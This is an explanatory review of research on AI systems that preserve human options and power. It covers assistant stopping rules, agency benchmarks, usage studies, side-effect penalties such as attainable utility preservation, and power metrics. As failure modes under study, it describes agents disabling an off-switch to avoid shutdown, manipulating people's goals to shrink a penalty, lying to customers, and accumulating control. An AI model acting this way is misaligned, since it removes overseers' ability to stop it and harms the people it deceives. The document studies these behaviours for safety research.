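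The model that estimates these probabilities is given the code so far but not the problem the program is meant to solve. It can finish a loop, but it has little basis for confident predictions about anything that depends on the task.

The assistant stops when the total surprisal of its tokens reaches 0.32 bits, so it doesn't always stop at a choice. If every token is 99% likely, it stops after 22 tokens, even in the middle of routine code.

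### From influence to predictability

The team's justification starts from effective empowerment at a single step, the information that a person's next token *X* carries about the later text *F*:

$$I(X;F\mid \text{past})=H(X\mid \text{past})-H(X\mid F,\text{past})\ \le\ H(X\mid \text{past})$$

They drop the second entropy. The remaining term, the uncertainty about what the person will write next, is an upper bound on how much the person's next token can influence the future. They estimate it from the one continuation the person actually wrote. If the bound is low, an assistant can write the token for the person without taking away much of their control.

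The bound is much less informative when it is high. Suppose a programmer tosses a coin between two debugging messages and later deletes the one they wrote. The first entropy is 1 bit, and so is the second, because nothing in the finished program shows which message it was. Effective empowerment is zero, but the bound is still 1 bit, so the assistant stops for a choice that made no difference. A toss-up between `command` and `cmd` as a variable name also counts as 1 bit, as much as a toss-up between two algorithms. This is partly a flaw in effective empowerment itself, which also counts the choice of name because the name stays in the later text.

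Estimating uncertainty from a single continuation can also cause the opposite error. If nine programmers in ten would sort a list at some point and one would not, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, which is above the threshold. But if the recorded programmer sorted the list, the estimate for that step is only 0.15 bits, and the training example may continue past the choice. Programmers who don't want to sort the list will then get suggestions that assume sorting.

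A larger gap between this rule and the aim of widening options is that the calculation leaves out what the programmer can do after the assistant has finished. The team argues that people who skip the routine parts reach their next real choice sooner. That is plausible for boilerplate code, but predictable text can also close off options, for instance when it follows a common design that is hard to change later.

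### Tests with simulated and real programmers

The training data came from 4,138 questions on the programming-contest site Codeforces. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions that stood in for human ones, with one attempt per question and no filter for correctness. The same model stood in for the programmer in tests on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. In each round it accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The team compared Empower with unmodified assistants and with assistants trained to write stretches of fixed length.

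| Assistant model | Problems solved: Empower | Problems solved: best alternative | Suggestions accepted: Empower | Suggestions accepted: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 65.9% | 53.0% |

Empower clearly led on problems solved. It also led when a larger Llama model played the programmer, even though that programmer accepted the unmodified assistants' suggestions more often when the team capped them at ten tokens. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but the detailed results show a gain of about that size for only one assistant, against one baseline. The comparison also has no run without an assistant, so it doesn't show how much the simulated programmer could have solved alone, or whether Empower helped more than the alternatives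 or just hindered less.

In the user study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on one of two Python problems without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

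Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (one-sided p = 0.015, two-sided about 0.03). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's (p = 0.0002). They later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.91 with the other assistant (p = 0.012).

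Much of this could be because the Empower assistant wrote less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted roughly 17, while the other assistant made about 333, of which they accepted roughly 21. Empower's suggestions were also 47% shorter on average, but people deleted only 26% fewer characters. Comparing it with an assistant trained simply to write less would have separated the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of length, but the team ran that comparison only with simulated programmers. The study supports the claim that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and assumes less. The team reports no results on whether participants finished more of the problem or had more control over the program.

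### When people delegate whole tasks

These experiments used small models and autocomplete, but many programmers now hand whole tasks to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt, occasionally more than a hundred.

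An agent could apply Empower's rule to decisions instead of tokens: it would carry out the steps it could confidently predict the person would choose, and ask the person about the rest. The Empower team suggests something similar. However, their method learns from what people write for themselves, and people who delegate leave few such records. If the training data came from agent-written code, the predictor would estimate what an agent would do.

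With a fixed threshold, the assistant also does more as its predictions improve. Suppose a better model learns our programmer's habits and raises the probability of `if command == "MOVE":` from 40% to 95%. The total is then 0.30 bits, so the assistant writes that line too. If the prediction is wrong, someone using autocomplete can reject the suggestion before it enters the program, but someone who has delegated the task may discover the mistake only after the agent has built on it.

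People can still be in control when an agent takes a long chain of actions. In Anthropic's data, an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions and a novice's about five. One possible reason is that experts give more precise instructions, which leave the agent fewer choices.

### Measuring assistants in use

Empower is a research method, and most people use general-purpose assistants trained in other ways. Several groups have measured how those assistants affect people's control over their own decisions. Their measures are broader than the number of outcomes a person can bring about, and include whether the person learns, reasons and judges for themselves.

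*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors, using 500 simulated requests for each behavior. A language model scored every answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults, and the researchers converted the average scores to percentages.

| Desired behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
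| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an unusual personal value against a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

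Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but did worst at respecting unusual values (25.1%). Scores for deferring important decisions ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic to 17.8% for xAI. Newer models weren't consistently better. The latest models tested asked clarifying questions far more often, but scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to 12–24% for Claude 4 models.

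These scores depend on contestable judgments about what supports a person. When asked to make a life decision for someone, assistants typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something, which lost points. But a recommendation closes no options if the person feels free to ignore it. Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to rate a sample of answers. The raters often disagreed, and the language model agreed with their average better than individual raters did. Each test was a single exchange, so the benchmark can't measure dependence that builds up over time.

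A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), uses longer conversations. It tested ten recent models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behavior in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the harmful behavior in 43.9%. On learning, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The researchers told the simulated users to push the models toward failure, for example by demanding a direct recommendation before a deadline, so the results measure performance under pressure rather than how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

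Records of real use are more encouraging. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. An automated classifier labeled 72% of them as led by the person with the AI assisting, and 18.2% as done by the AI with little or no human input. The AI worked with little or no human input in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. The sample excludes agents such as Claude Code, where people probably delegate more work.

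People substantially reworked the output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, but in only 52% of those with the highest stakes. Requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21% between the same two groups. Shao and colleagues describe this pattern both as closer scrutiny and as a possible weakening of human oversight, and their data aren't enough to tell which it is.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if an assistant leaves them with false beliefs, or with value judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. Those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for such harm.

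Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer still, with people appearing to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to mention it. The classifiers are also imprecise. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels.

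Users' approval offers little protection against disempowering replies. In a separate set of conversations, users gave positive ratings more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during an assistant's training, on 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much.

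Empower doesn't use ratings, so it doesn't rely on approval. Its stopping rule might also help with a pattern Sharma and colleagues found, in which the assistant writes complete romantic messages and people appear to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying that the message "wasn't me". It is hard to predict what a person would say to their partner, so an assistant that followed the rule would leave the person to write most of the message.

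## What if the agent is only penalized for reducing human options?

The assistants described so far exist to help with whatever a person is doing. Many machines instead have a job of their own, such as carrying a box across a room, and the concern is what they ruin along the way. For these machines, designers can keep the ordinary reward for the job and subtract a penalty for the options that the agent takes away:

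$$\text{total reward}=\text{task reward}-\beta\times\text{options lost}$$

The agent earns nothing for adding options, and the penalty weight β determines how large a loss of options the task can justify. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares making an omelette with crossing a room that has a vase in it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. Walking into the vase saves only a few steps, so the penalty should outweigh that benefit. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

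The formula leaves open whose options count. Most research on such penalties has counted the agent's own.

### The agent's abilities as a stand-in

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is the method that Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one. It then pays for any action that changes those abilities:

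$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *R* is the reward for the job, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q_i(s,a)* is the agent's attainable utility for goal *i* if it takes action *a* now and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The vertical bars mean that gains are penalized as much as losses. The denominator turns the penalty into a fraction of the agent's total ability, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the experiments, finishing the job earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, which left the agent unable to do anything else. The fraction was then 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished the job.

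Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to:

- get past a crate without wedging it in a corner;
- reach its goal without bumping into a pacing person;
- accept shutdown instead of disabling an off-switch;
- take a vase off a conveyor belt and leave it off;
- let a pallet travel to a person without blocking it.

They also changed one design choice at a time.

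| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

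The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five prevented side effects. This supports the method's premise that the abilities to pursue very different goals tend to rise and fall together.

Full AUP also compares outcomes several steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal by 250 compared with being shut down, but the one-step comparison measures a change of 1.

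All these abilities belong to the agent. When Turner proposed the method in 2018, he considered measuring what people could achieve, but decided against it because it was complicated and the agent's own abilities seemed to produce better behavior. The agent's abilities are a good proxy for people's when the same event reduces both, as breaking a vase does, but not when their abilities differ. If a robot locks a person's door and keeps the key, the person loses access to everything beyond it, while the robot loses almost nothing.

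An early commenter on the proposal raised a different objection, that a penalty on any change in what people can achieve would stop the AI from ever helping them. AUP would have the same fault if the agent's abilities really did track people's. Turner replied that people can switch off an agent they dislike, which gives the agent a reason to do things they approve of. The commenter thought this helped only partly, because such an agent could not stop an approaching asteroid even if it knew that everyone wanted it to.

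### Why gains should be free

The objection holds up in a small example. A person might have any of three goals, and the table shows how well they could achieve each one after the agent acts.

| Agent's action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty on any change | Penalty on losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

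Action A makes the third goal unreachable, while B harms nothing and helps with two goals. If both do the job equally well, a penalty on any change favors A, the harmful action, while a penalty on losses alone favors B. Dividing by the total of 1.8, as AUP does, shrinks both penalties for change, but A's is still smaller.

AUP penalizes gains in the agent's abilities to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown also takes away the person's ability to stop it. A penalty only on losses in human abilities therefore discourages this too, provided that at least one goal on the list depends on stopping the agent.

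*Relative reachability*, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, already counts only losses:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

*R(x;s)* is the agent's attainable utility from *x* when its only goal is to reach *s*. The formula compares the present state *s_t* with a baseline *s′_t* and averages the losses in *R* over all states *s*, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. An earlier type of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to its starting state, so breaking one vase already incurred the maximum penalty.

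Later work has not settled on penalizing only losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's penalty for changes in both directions but replaces the attainable utilities with any scoring functions the designers choose. It also adjusts λ while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers could use estimates of human ability as the scores, but they would then have to drop the penalty for gains to keep the agent from favoring A over B again.

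### Measuring people directly

In 2020 Turner proposed a standard that does refer to people. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if switching it on leaves a person at least as able to achieve every goal in the set as leaving it off:

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on})\ \ge\ V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off})\qquad\text{for every goal } P$$

*pol(P)* is what the person would do if *P* were their goal, given their intelligence and the mistakes they would make. *V* is how well that works out, given how the AI behaves. Action B meets this standard, but action A fails it on the third goal. A calculator is non-obstructive for ordinary goals. An AI that took over the world to impose the values people held at the time would obstruct most other goals, including those people might later adopt.

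Non-obstruction is a way of judging an AI, and Turner gave no training method or experiment for it. It is also very strict because it covers "every goal", so scrambling an egg obstructs anyone who wants that egg whole. Turner leaves out silly goals, such as never switching on any AI, and notes that an irreversible action need not affect most goals that matter. Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive therefore depends on who chooses the goals.

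Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, turned the concern for others into a reward that an agent can learn from. In their basic setup, the agent finishes its job and then other people or machines use the same environment. The agent has a set of value functions *V*, each with a probability *P(V)*. A value function gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state, so each one might represent a different person or a different guess about the same person. In the losses-only version, the agent's reward on reaching its final state *s′* is:

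$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

The reward for the job is *r₁*, and *s₀* is the agent's starting state. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, leaving someone worse off than at the start lowers the agent's reward, but leaving them better off doesn't raise it. Alamdari and colleagues also tried versions without this cap, which do reward the agent for helping.

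Their main experiment used an uncapped version in a grid world modeled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to build a box in a factory, and there is only one factory key. An agent loses 1 point for every step. With α₂ at zero, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't build its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returns the key on its way out. With larger values, it also carries extra wood to the factory and leaves the key near the door where the second agent will enter. Under the capped formula, the first agent would have a reason to return the key but not to bring the extra wood.

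When both agents work at the same time, a selfish first agent scores −24 and leaves the other with −123. If the first agent returns the key, its own score falls by one point to −25, and the other's rises by 90 points to −33. Very little consideration for the other agent is therefore enough to make the first agent return the key, since any α₂ above 1/90, or about 0.011, will do. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, and scores −33 while the other scores −25.

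They also compared the formulas in a scene with a doll. Several agents start in different places and want to play with the doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If it maximizes the average, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it considers only the worst-off agent, it moves the doll to shorten the longest walk. Under the losses-only formula, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would lengthen someone's walk and it gets no reward for shortening the others' walks.

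The value functions in these grid worlds are given in advance. Alamdari and colleagues did not address where a realistic set of value functions would come from, or how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI agents that must consider people with differing values.

One respondent in the forum thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* doubts that this difficulty will go away. Their impression is that harmful side effects in the real world are too complex to capture without a great deal of human input, and that designers who had that input could teach the agent human values and do without the penalty. The argument is weaker against a losses-only penalty, which requires less than a full account of human values. Designers need to know which goals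 people might plausibly have, such as reaching their medicine, but not which one a person will choose.

### Which losses must the agent prevent?

The penalty measures any loss by comparing the agent's effect with a baseline course of events. Suppose the three goals again stand at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a fire that the agent did not start is about to reduce the third to 0. The agent can put the fire out.

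| Penalty | Cost of letting it burn | Cost of putting it out |
|---|---|---|
| Losses compared with the starting state | 0.3 | 0 |
| Losses compared with inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Any change compared with inaction | 0 | 0.3 |

An agent whose penalty is measured against the starting state has to fight the fire. If it is penalized only for losses compared with inaction, it can fight the fire but gains nothing by doing so. If it is penalized for any change compared with inaction, it has a reason to let the fire burn, which is the commenter's point about the asteroid.

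A duty to prevent losses covers fires, but also every other change, including those people make on purpose. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, no future can contain that sushi, so an agent that measures losses against the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Counting human options instead of the agent's would not solve this, because the customer also loses the option of eating that sushi later.

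Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, call this an incentive to *interfere* and show how to remove it. Their agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do tasks that someone might set it later. Each possible future task *i* means reaching some goal state, and *V_i* is γ raised to the number of steps needed to get there. The basic bonus is proportional to the average of *V_i*(*s*) over all tasks. The corrected bonus, in a world without chance, uses this in place of *V_i*(*s*):

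$$\min\big(V_i(s),\,V_i(s')\big)$$

Here *s′* is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. For the three human goals, the uncapped total is 1.8 for doing nothing, 1.7 for action A and 2.4 for action B. With the cap, the totals are 1.8, 1.5 and 1.8, so the agent is penalized for reducing human options but no longer rewarded for increasing them.

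Without the cap, the agent has a strong incentive to interfere. In the paper's smallest example, the world will move irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. With γ at 0.99, the agent blocks the change unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to call for the new state as for the old one.

In the sushi restaurant, an agent with the uncapped bonus interfered with the sushi in every episode, and an agent with the capped bonus never did. Both avoided breaking a vase and wedging boxes into corners. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state still wedged the boxes, because the tasks already involved irreversible steps and it had no more of that reward to lose. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest world, which had three boxes. When a small neural network replaced it, the capped agent interfered with the sushi in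 about 5% of episodes. In the three-box world, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

The bonus depends on what the agent can do later, so people affect it only as part of the agent's surroundings. But the cap works the same way for any list of abilities, including human ones.

Inaction is hard to define outside a grid world. For a robot halfway down a staircase with a person in its arms, doing nothing could mean standing still or letting go. Chance is another difficulty. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it would have to compare its effect with what was going to happen that day, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do that outside a simulation.

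Non-obstruction has a similar problem, because it compares the AI with what people would do if it were switched off. If they would switch on a similar AI instead, the comparison shows almost nothing. If another AI was about to destroy everything, an AI that destroys everything first passes the test. Turner suggests imagining that people pursue their goals by their own means for a limited time, such as a month.

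### Why a penalty requires less control

An agent rewarded for increasing human options can always use more resources, just as a robot with more keys can open more doors. If the agent is instead penalized only for reducing those options, measured against an inaction baseline, doing nothing already brings the penalty to zero, and gaining more control can't lower it further. Krakovna and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their capped bonus, showing that in a deterministic world no other behavior earns more of it than the default course does.

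This advantage disappears if the agent must also prevent losses that others cause. Alamdari and colleagues give an example with the uncapped reward. An agent's shortest path runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent takes the longer path itself. With a weight of 10, each trip through the garden counts as 200 points, so the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well. Under a losses-only penalty with an inaction baseline, the fence would not reduce the penalty, because the third agent would have taken the shortcut even if the first agent had done nothing. The third agent's longer walk would count as a loss.

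An agent penalized only for reducing human options still has a reason to gain control if control helps it do its job. A robot that collects spare keys from a drawer nobody uses takes no options from anyone at the time, so it gets no penalty. AUP would penalize it because the keys add to the robot's own abilities.

### Ways around a losses-only penalty

If the penalty depends only on a total, gains on some goals can cancel out losses on others. Suppose action A had raised the second goal to 0.9 instead of 0.8. The total would still be 1.8, even though the third goal is out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to a penalty on lost empowerment, which would not apply when an action replaces one reachable state with another. If a person can walk to sixteen places and a robot closes off four while opening four others, the person's empowerment remains 4 bits. Counting losses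 separately for each goal prevents this.

Penalizing only reductions still lets a benefit offset a harm when both are counted in the same number. In the considerate agent's formula, *V* is everything a person can expect from the future. If the robot wrecks someone's bicycle and leaves a bus pass worth as much to them, *V* is unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues concede that their agent might do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. They also allow one value function to stand for a group, in which case a benefit to one member can cancel a harm to another.

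An agent can also offset its effects over time. In the conveyor-belt test, the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Penalizing only losses of human options wouldn't cause this, since an intact vase is a gain. But it would let the agent take back gains it had given the person. If the agent raises the third goal from 0.3 to 0.6 one day and lowers it to 0.3 the next, the person is no worse off than in the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized.

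The *stepwise* baseline in full AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Lowering the goal from 0.6 to 0.3 then incurs a penalty of 0.3, regardless of who raised it. But this baseline gives the agent no reason to undo its own damage. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Because the penalty takes future effects into account, the agent is penalized for that risk when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare with inaction from the start, and to write the task reward so that it covers lasting results, such as the vase being off the belt.

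Another loophole is that the considerate agent is penalized for others' losses only when it reaches a final state. If those losses are large, it may do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards count in full, and some policy is sure to reach a final state.

An agent might also reduce its penalty by changing what people want. Suppose the agent weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and learns those weights from what the person says and does. Action A carries a penalty of 0.3 times the weight of the third goal. If the agent first persuades the person that the third goal isn't worth wanting, that weight falls toward zero, and so does the penalty. Designers can block this by fixing the list of goals and their weights before the agent acts, but the penalty then ignores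 changes of mind that the agent didn't cause.

A penalty based on a fixed list can still miss some manipulation if it assumes that people act perfectly. For example, if a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that the red shoes are sold out, the customer could still buy them by ignoring the assistant. Their attainable utility, which assumes the best possible actions, therefore hasn't changed. The lie does count under non-obstruction, which is based on what the customer would actually do. By Turner's test, the assistant is manipulating customers if they end up with blue shoes whatever they originally wanted, which obstructs everyone who wanted another color.

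To apply that test, an agent would need to predict how a person would act on goals they don't have. Turner considers this infeasible and offers non-obstruction as a tool for analysis. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyze non-obstruction alongside *shutdown instructability*, a formal condition based on an agent that follows a person's instructions without influencing them inappropriately. They prove that an agent meeting this condition shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

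## How can human power be measured by the goals people can reach?

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham base an agent's entire objective on predictions of how a person would act on goals they don't have, though Turner considered such predictions infeasible. They set out a first version in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and revised the theory in August 2026. Their agent uses a model of how a person would pursue each of many possible goals to estimate how likely the person is to reach each one. It then combines these estimates into a single number, measured in bits, that represents the person's power. The agent doesn't try to work out which goal the person actually has.

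Heitzig and Potham reject empowerment for this role because it leaves out what people want, the mistakes they make and what they believe about the agent. The board of useless switches has 9 bits of empowerment but puts no goal within reach. Empowerment is also calculated for the best possible spread of actions, so a panel of a thousand buttons with different effects counts for about 10 bits, even if most people would press the wrong one. A button that summons a robot counts like any other option, even though it is no use to someone who doesn't know what it does.

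### From goals to bits

In this theory, a goal is the set of all states in which the person has what they want. The goal "be in the kitchen" includes every state in which the person is there, whatever else is true. "Never enter the room" concerns a whole path, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it becomes a set of states if each state includes a record of what happened before. For every state, the list of goals someone might have must include at least one that the state satisfies.

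The *goal-attainment capability* for a goal *g* is the discounted probability that the person reaches it:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the process ends outside *g*, the capability is 0. The average over next states *s′* accounts for chance, the agent's behavior, other people's behavior and how this person would act if *g* were their goal.

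When the kitchen is three steps away and γ is 0.9, someone who always steps the right way has a capability of about 0.73, the same as their attainable utility. If they absent-mindedly stand still one time in five, their capability falls to about 0.68, but their attainable utility doesn't change.

*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

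The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. To see what it does, picture a person with two levers. In one room, each lever reliably produces its own outcome. In another, each lever tosses a coin between two outcomes, so there are four possible outcomes, and the person gets the one they want half the time. Leaving out discounting, their power with ζ = 2 is:

$$\log_2(1^2+1^2)=1\text{ bit}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\left(4\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\right)=0\text{ bits}$$

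Empowerment is 1 bit in both rooms, and so is individual power if the exponent ζ is 1. A larger ζ gives more weight to outcomes the person can rely on.

These sums leave out the person's current state. Because the list of goals covers every state, the person has always reached at least one goal, which adds 1 to the sum. Including it gives the two rooms about 1.6 bits and 1 bit, and keeps power from falling below zero. The ranking stays the same, so the examples below also leave out the current state.

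Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. Someone who can reliably choose among sixteen places has 4 bits. On the moving floor, which carries the person to one of sixteen places at random, the sum is 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16, which gives −4 bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret the first case as the person having all the power and the second as nature having it, and only an exponent of 2 puts the two equally far from zero. The argument doesn't draw on evidence about how much people value reliability.

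### What forces this formula

The formula for individual power follows from a list of requirements:

- Only the capabilities count, not which goal has which one.
- A higher capability for any goal means more power.
- If two situations offer the same capability for some goal, that goal doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
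- An equal delay to every goal doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher.
- The power someone has in two unrelated situations adds up.

Heitzig and Potham prove that the first four requirements force a sum over goals, with the same function applied to each capability. The fifth makes that function curve upward. The sixth makes it *C* to the power ζ, so a delay that multiplies every capability by 0.9 multiplies the whole sum by 0.9 to the power ζ and doesn't change the ranking. The last requirement makes the outer function a logarithm. For example, a person who can go to any of four places has 2 bits of power. If they can also turn a lamp on or off, they have eight combinations and 3 bits.

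The fifth requirement is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of reaching their medicine and a 40% chance of reaching their phone, and an agent can change these chances to 90% and 10%. The change raises the sum of the squared probabilities from 0.52 to 0.82, so the agent has a reason to make it, even though the person could then rarely reach the phone. A preference for reliability looks harmless in the example of the two levers because no goal there becomes harder to reach in order to make another easier.

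The requirements for goal-attainment capability narrow the choice less, leaving a family of possible formulas. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

No requirement determines which goals belong on the list. If there is one goal for each place to stand, opening the twelve-place corridor scores 4 bits and opening the cupboard with the medicine scores 2.3, so the corridor still scores higher, as it does with empowerment. The cupboard scores higher only if designers divide up the goals differently, for example by including many that depend on the person's health.

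Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, since some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to treat every possible state, including its history, as a goal, but this brings back the problem with the switchboard. When every partial and complete history counts as a goal, a person who makes no mistakes has about 9.2 bits of power with the useless switches and 4.8 bits with the controls that work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an objective of this kind can be gamed through the choice of its goal list, and they don't claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

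### How many options should the agent offer?

An agent that maximizes empowerment would give people as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's agent would stop at some point, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. They use the same model of imperfect choice as Myers and colleagues, which here makes a person *e*^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With *k* options on the menu, the chance of picking the right one is:

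$$p(k)=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

If each option serves a different goal, all *k* goals have this capability, and the person's power is log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ *p(k)*. The first term rises as the menu grows and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/*k* = ζ/(*e*^β + *k* − 1), so the best menu size is:

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that comes to about 19 options.

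| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 | 5.32 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

With the best menu, the person gets what they want only slightly more than half the time. The result is similar at values of β other than 3, provided the person chooses fairly carefully, because substituting the best *k* into *p(k)* gives a success rate close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half when ζ is 2. If the person chooses more carefully, the agent lengthens the menu until they again make mistakes about half the time. For a success rate of nine in ten, ζ would have to be about 10.

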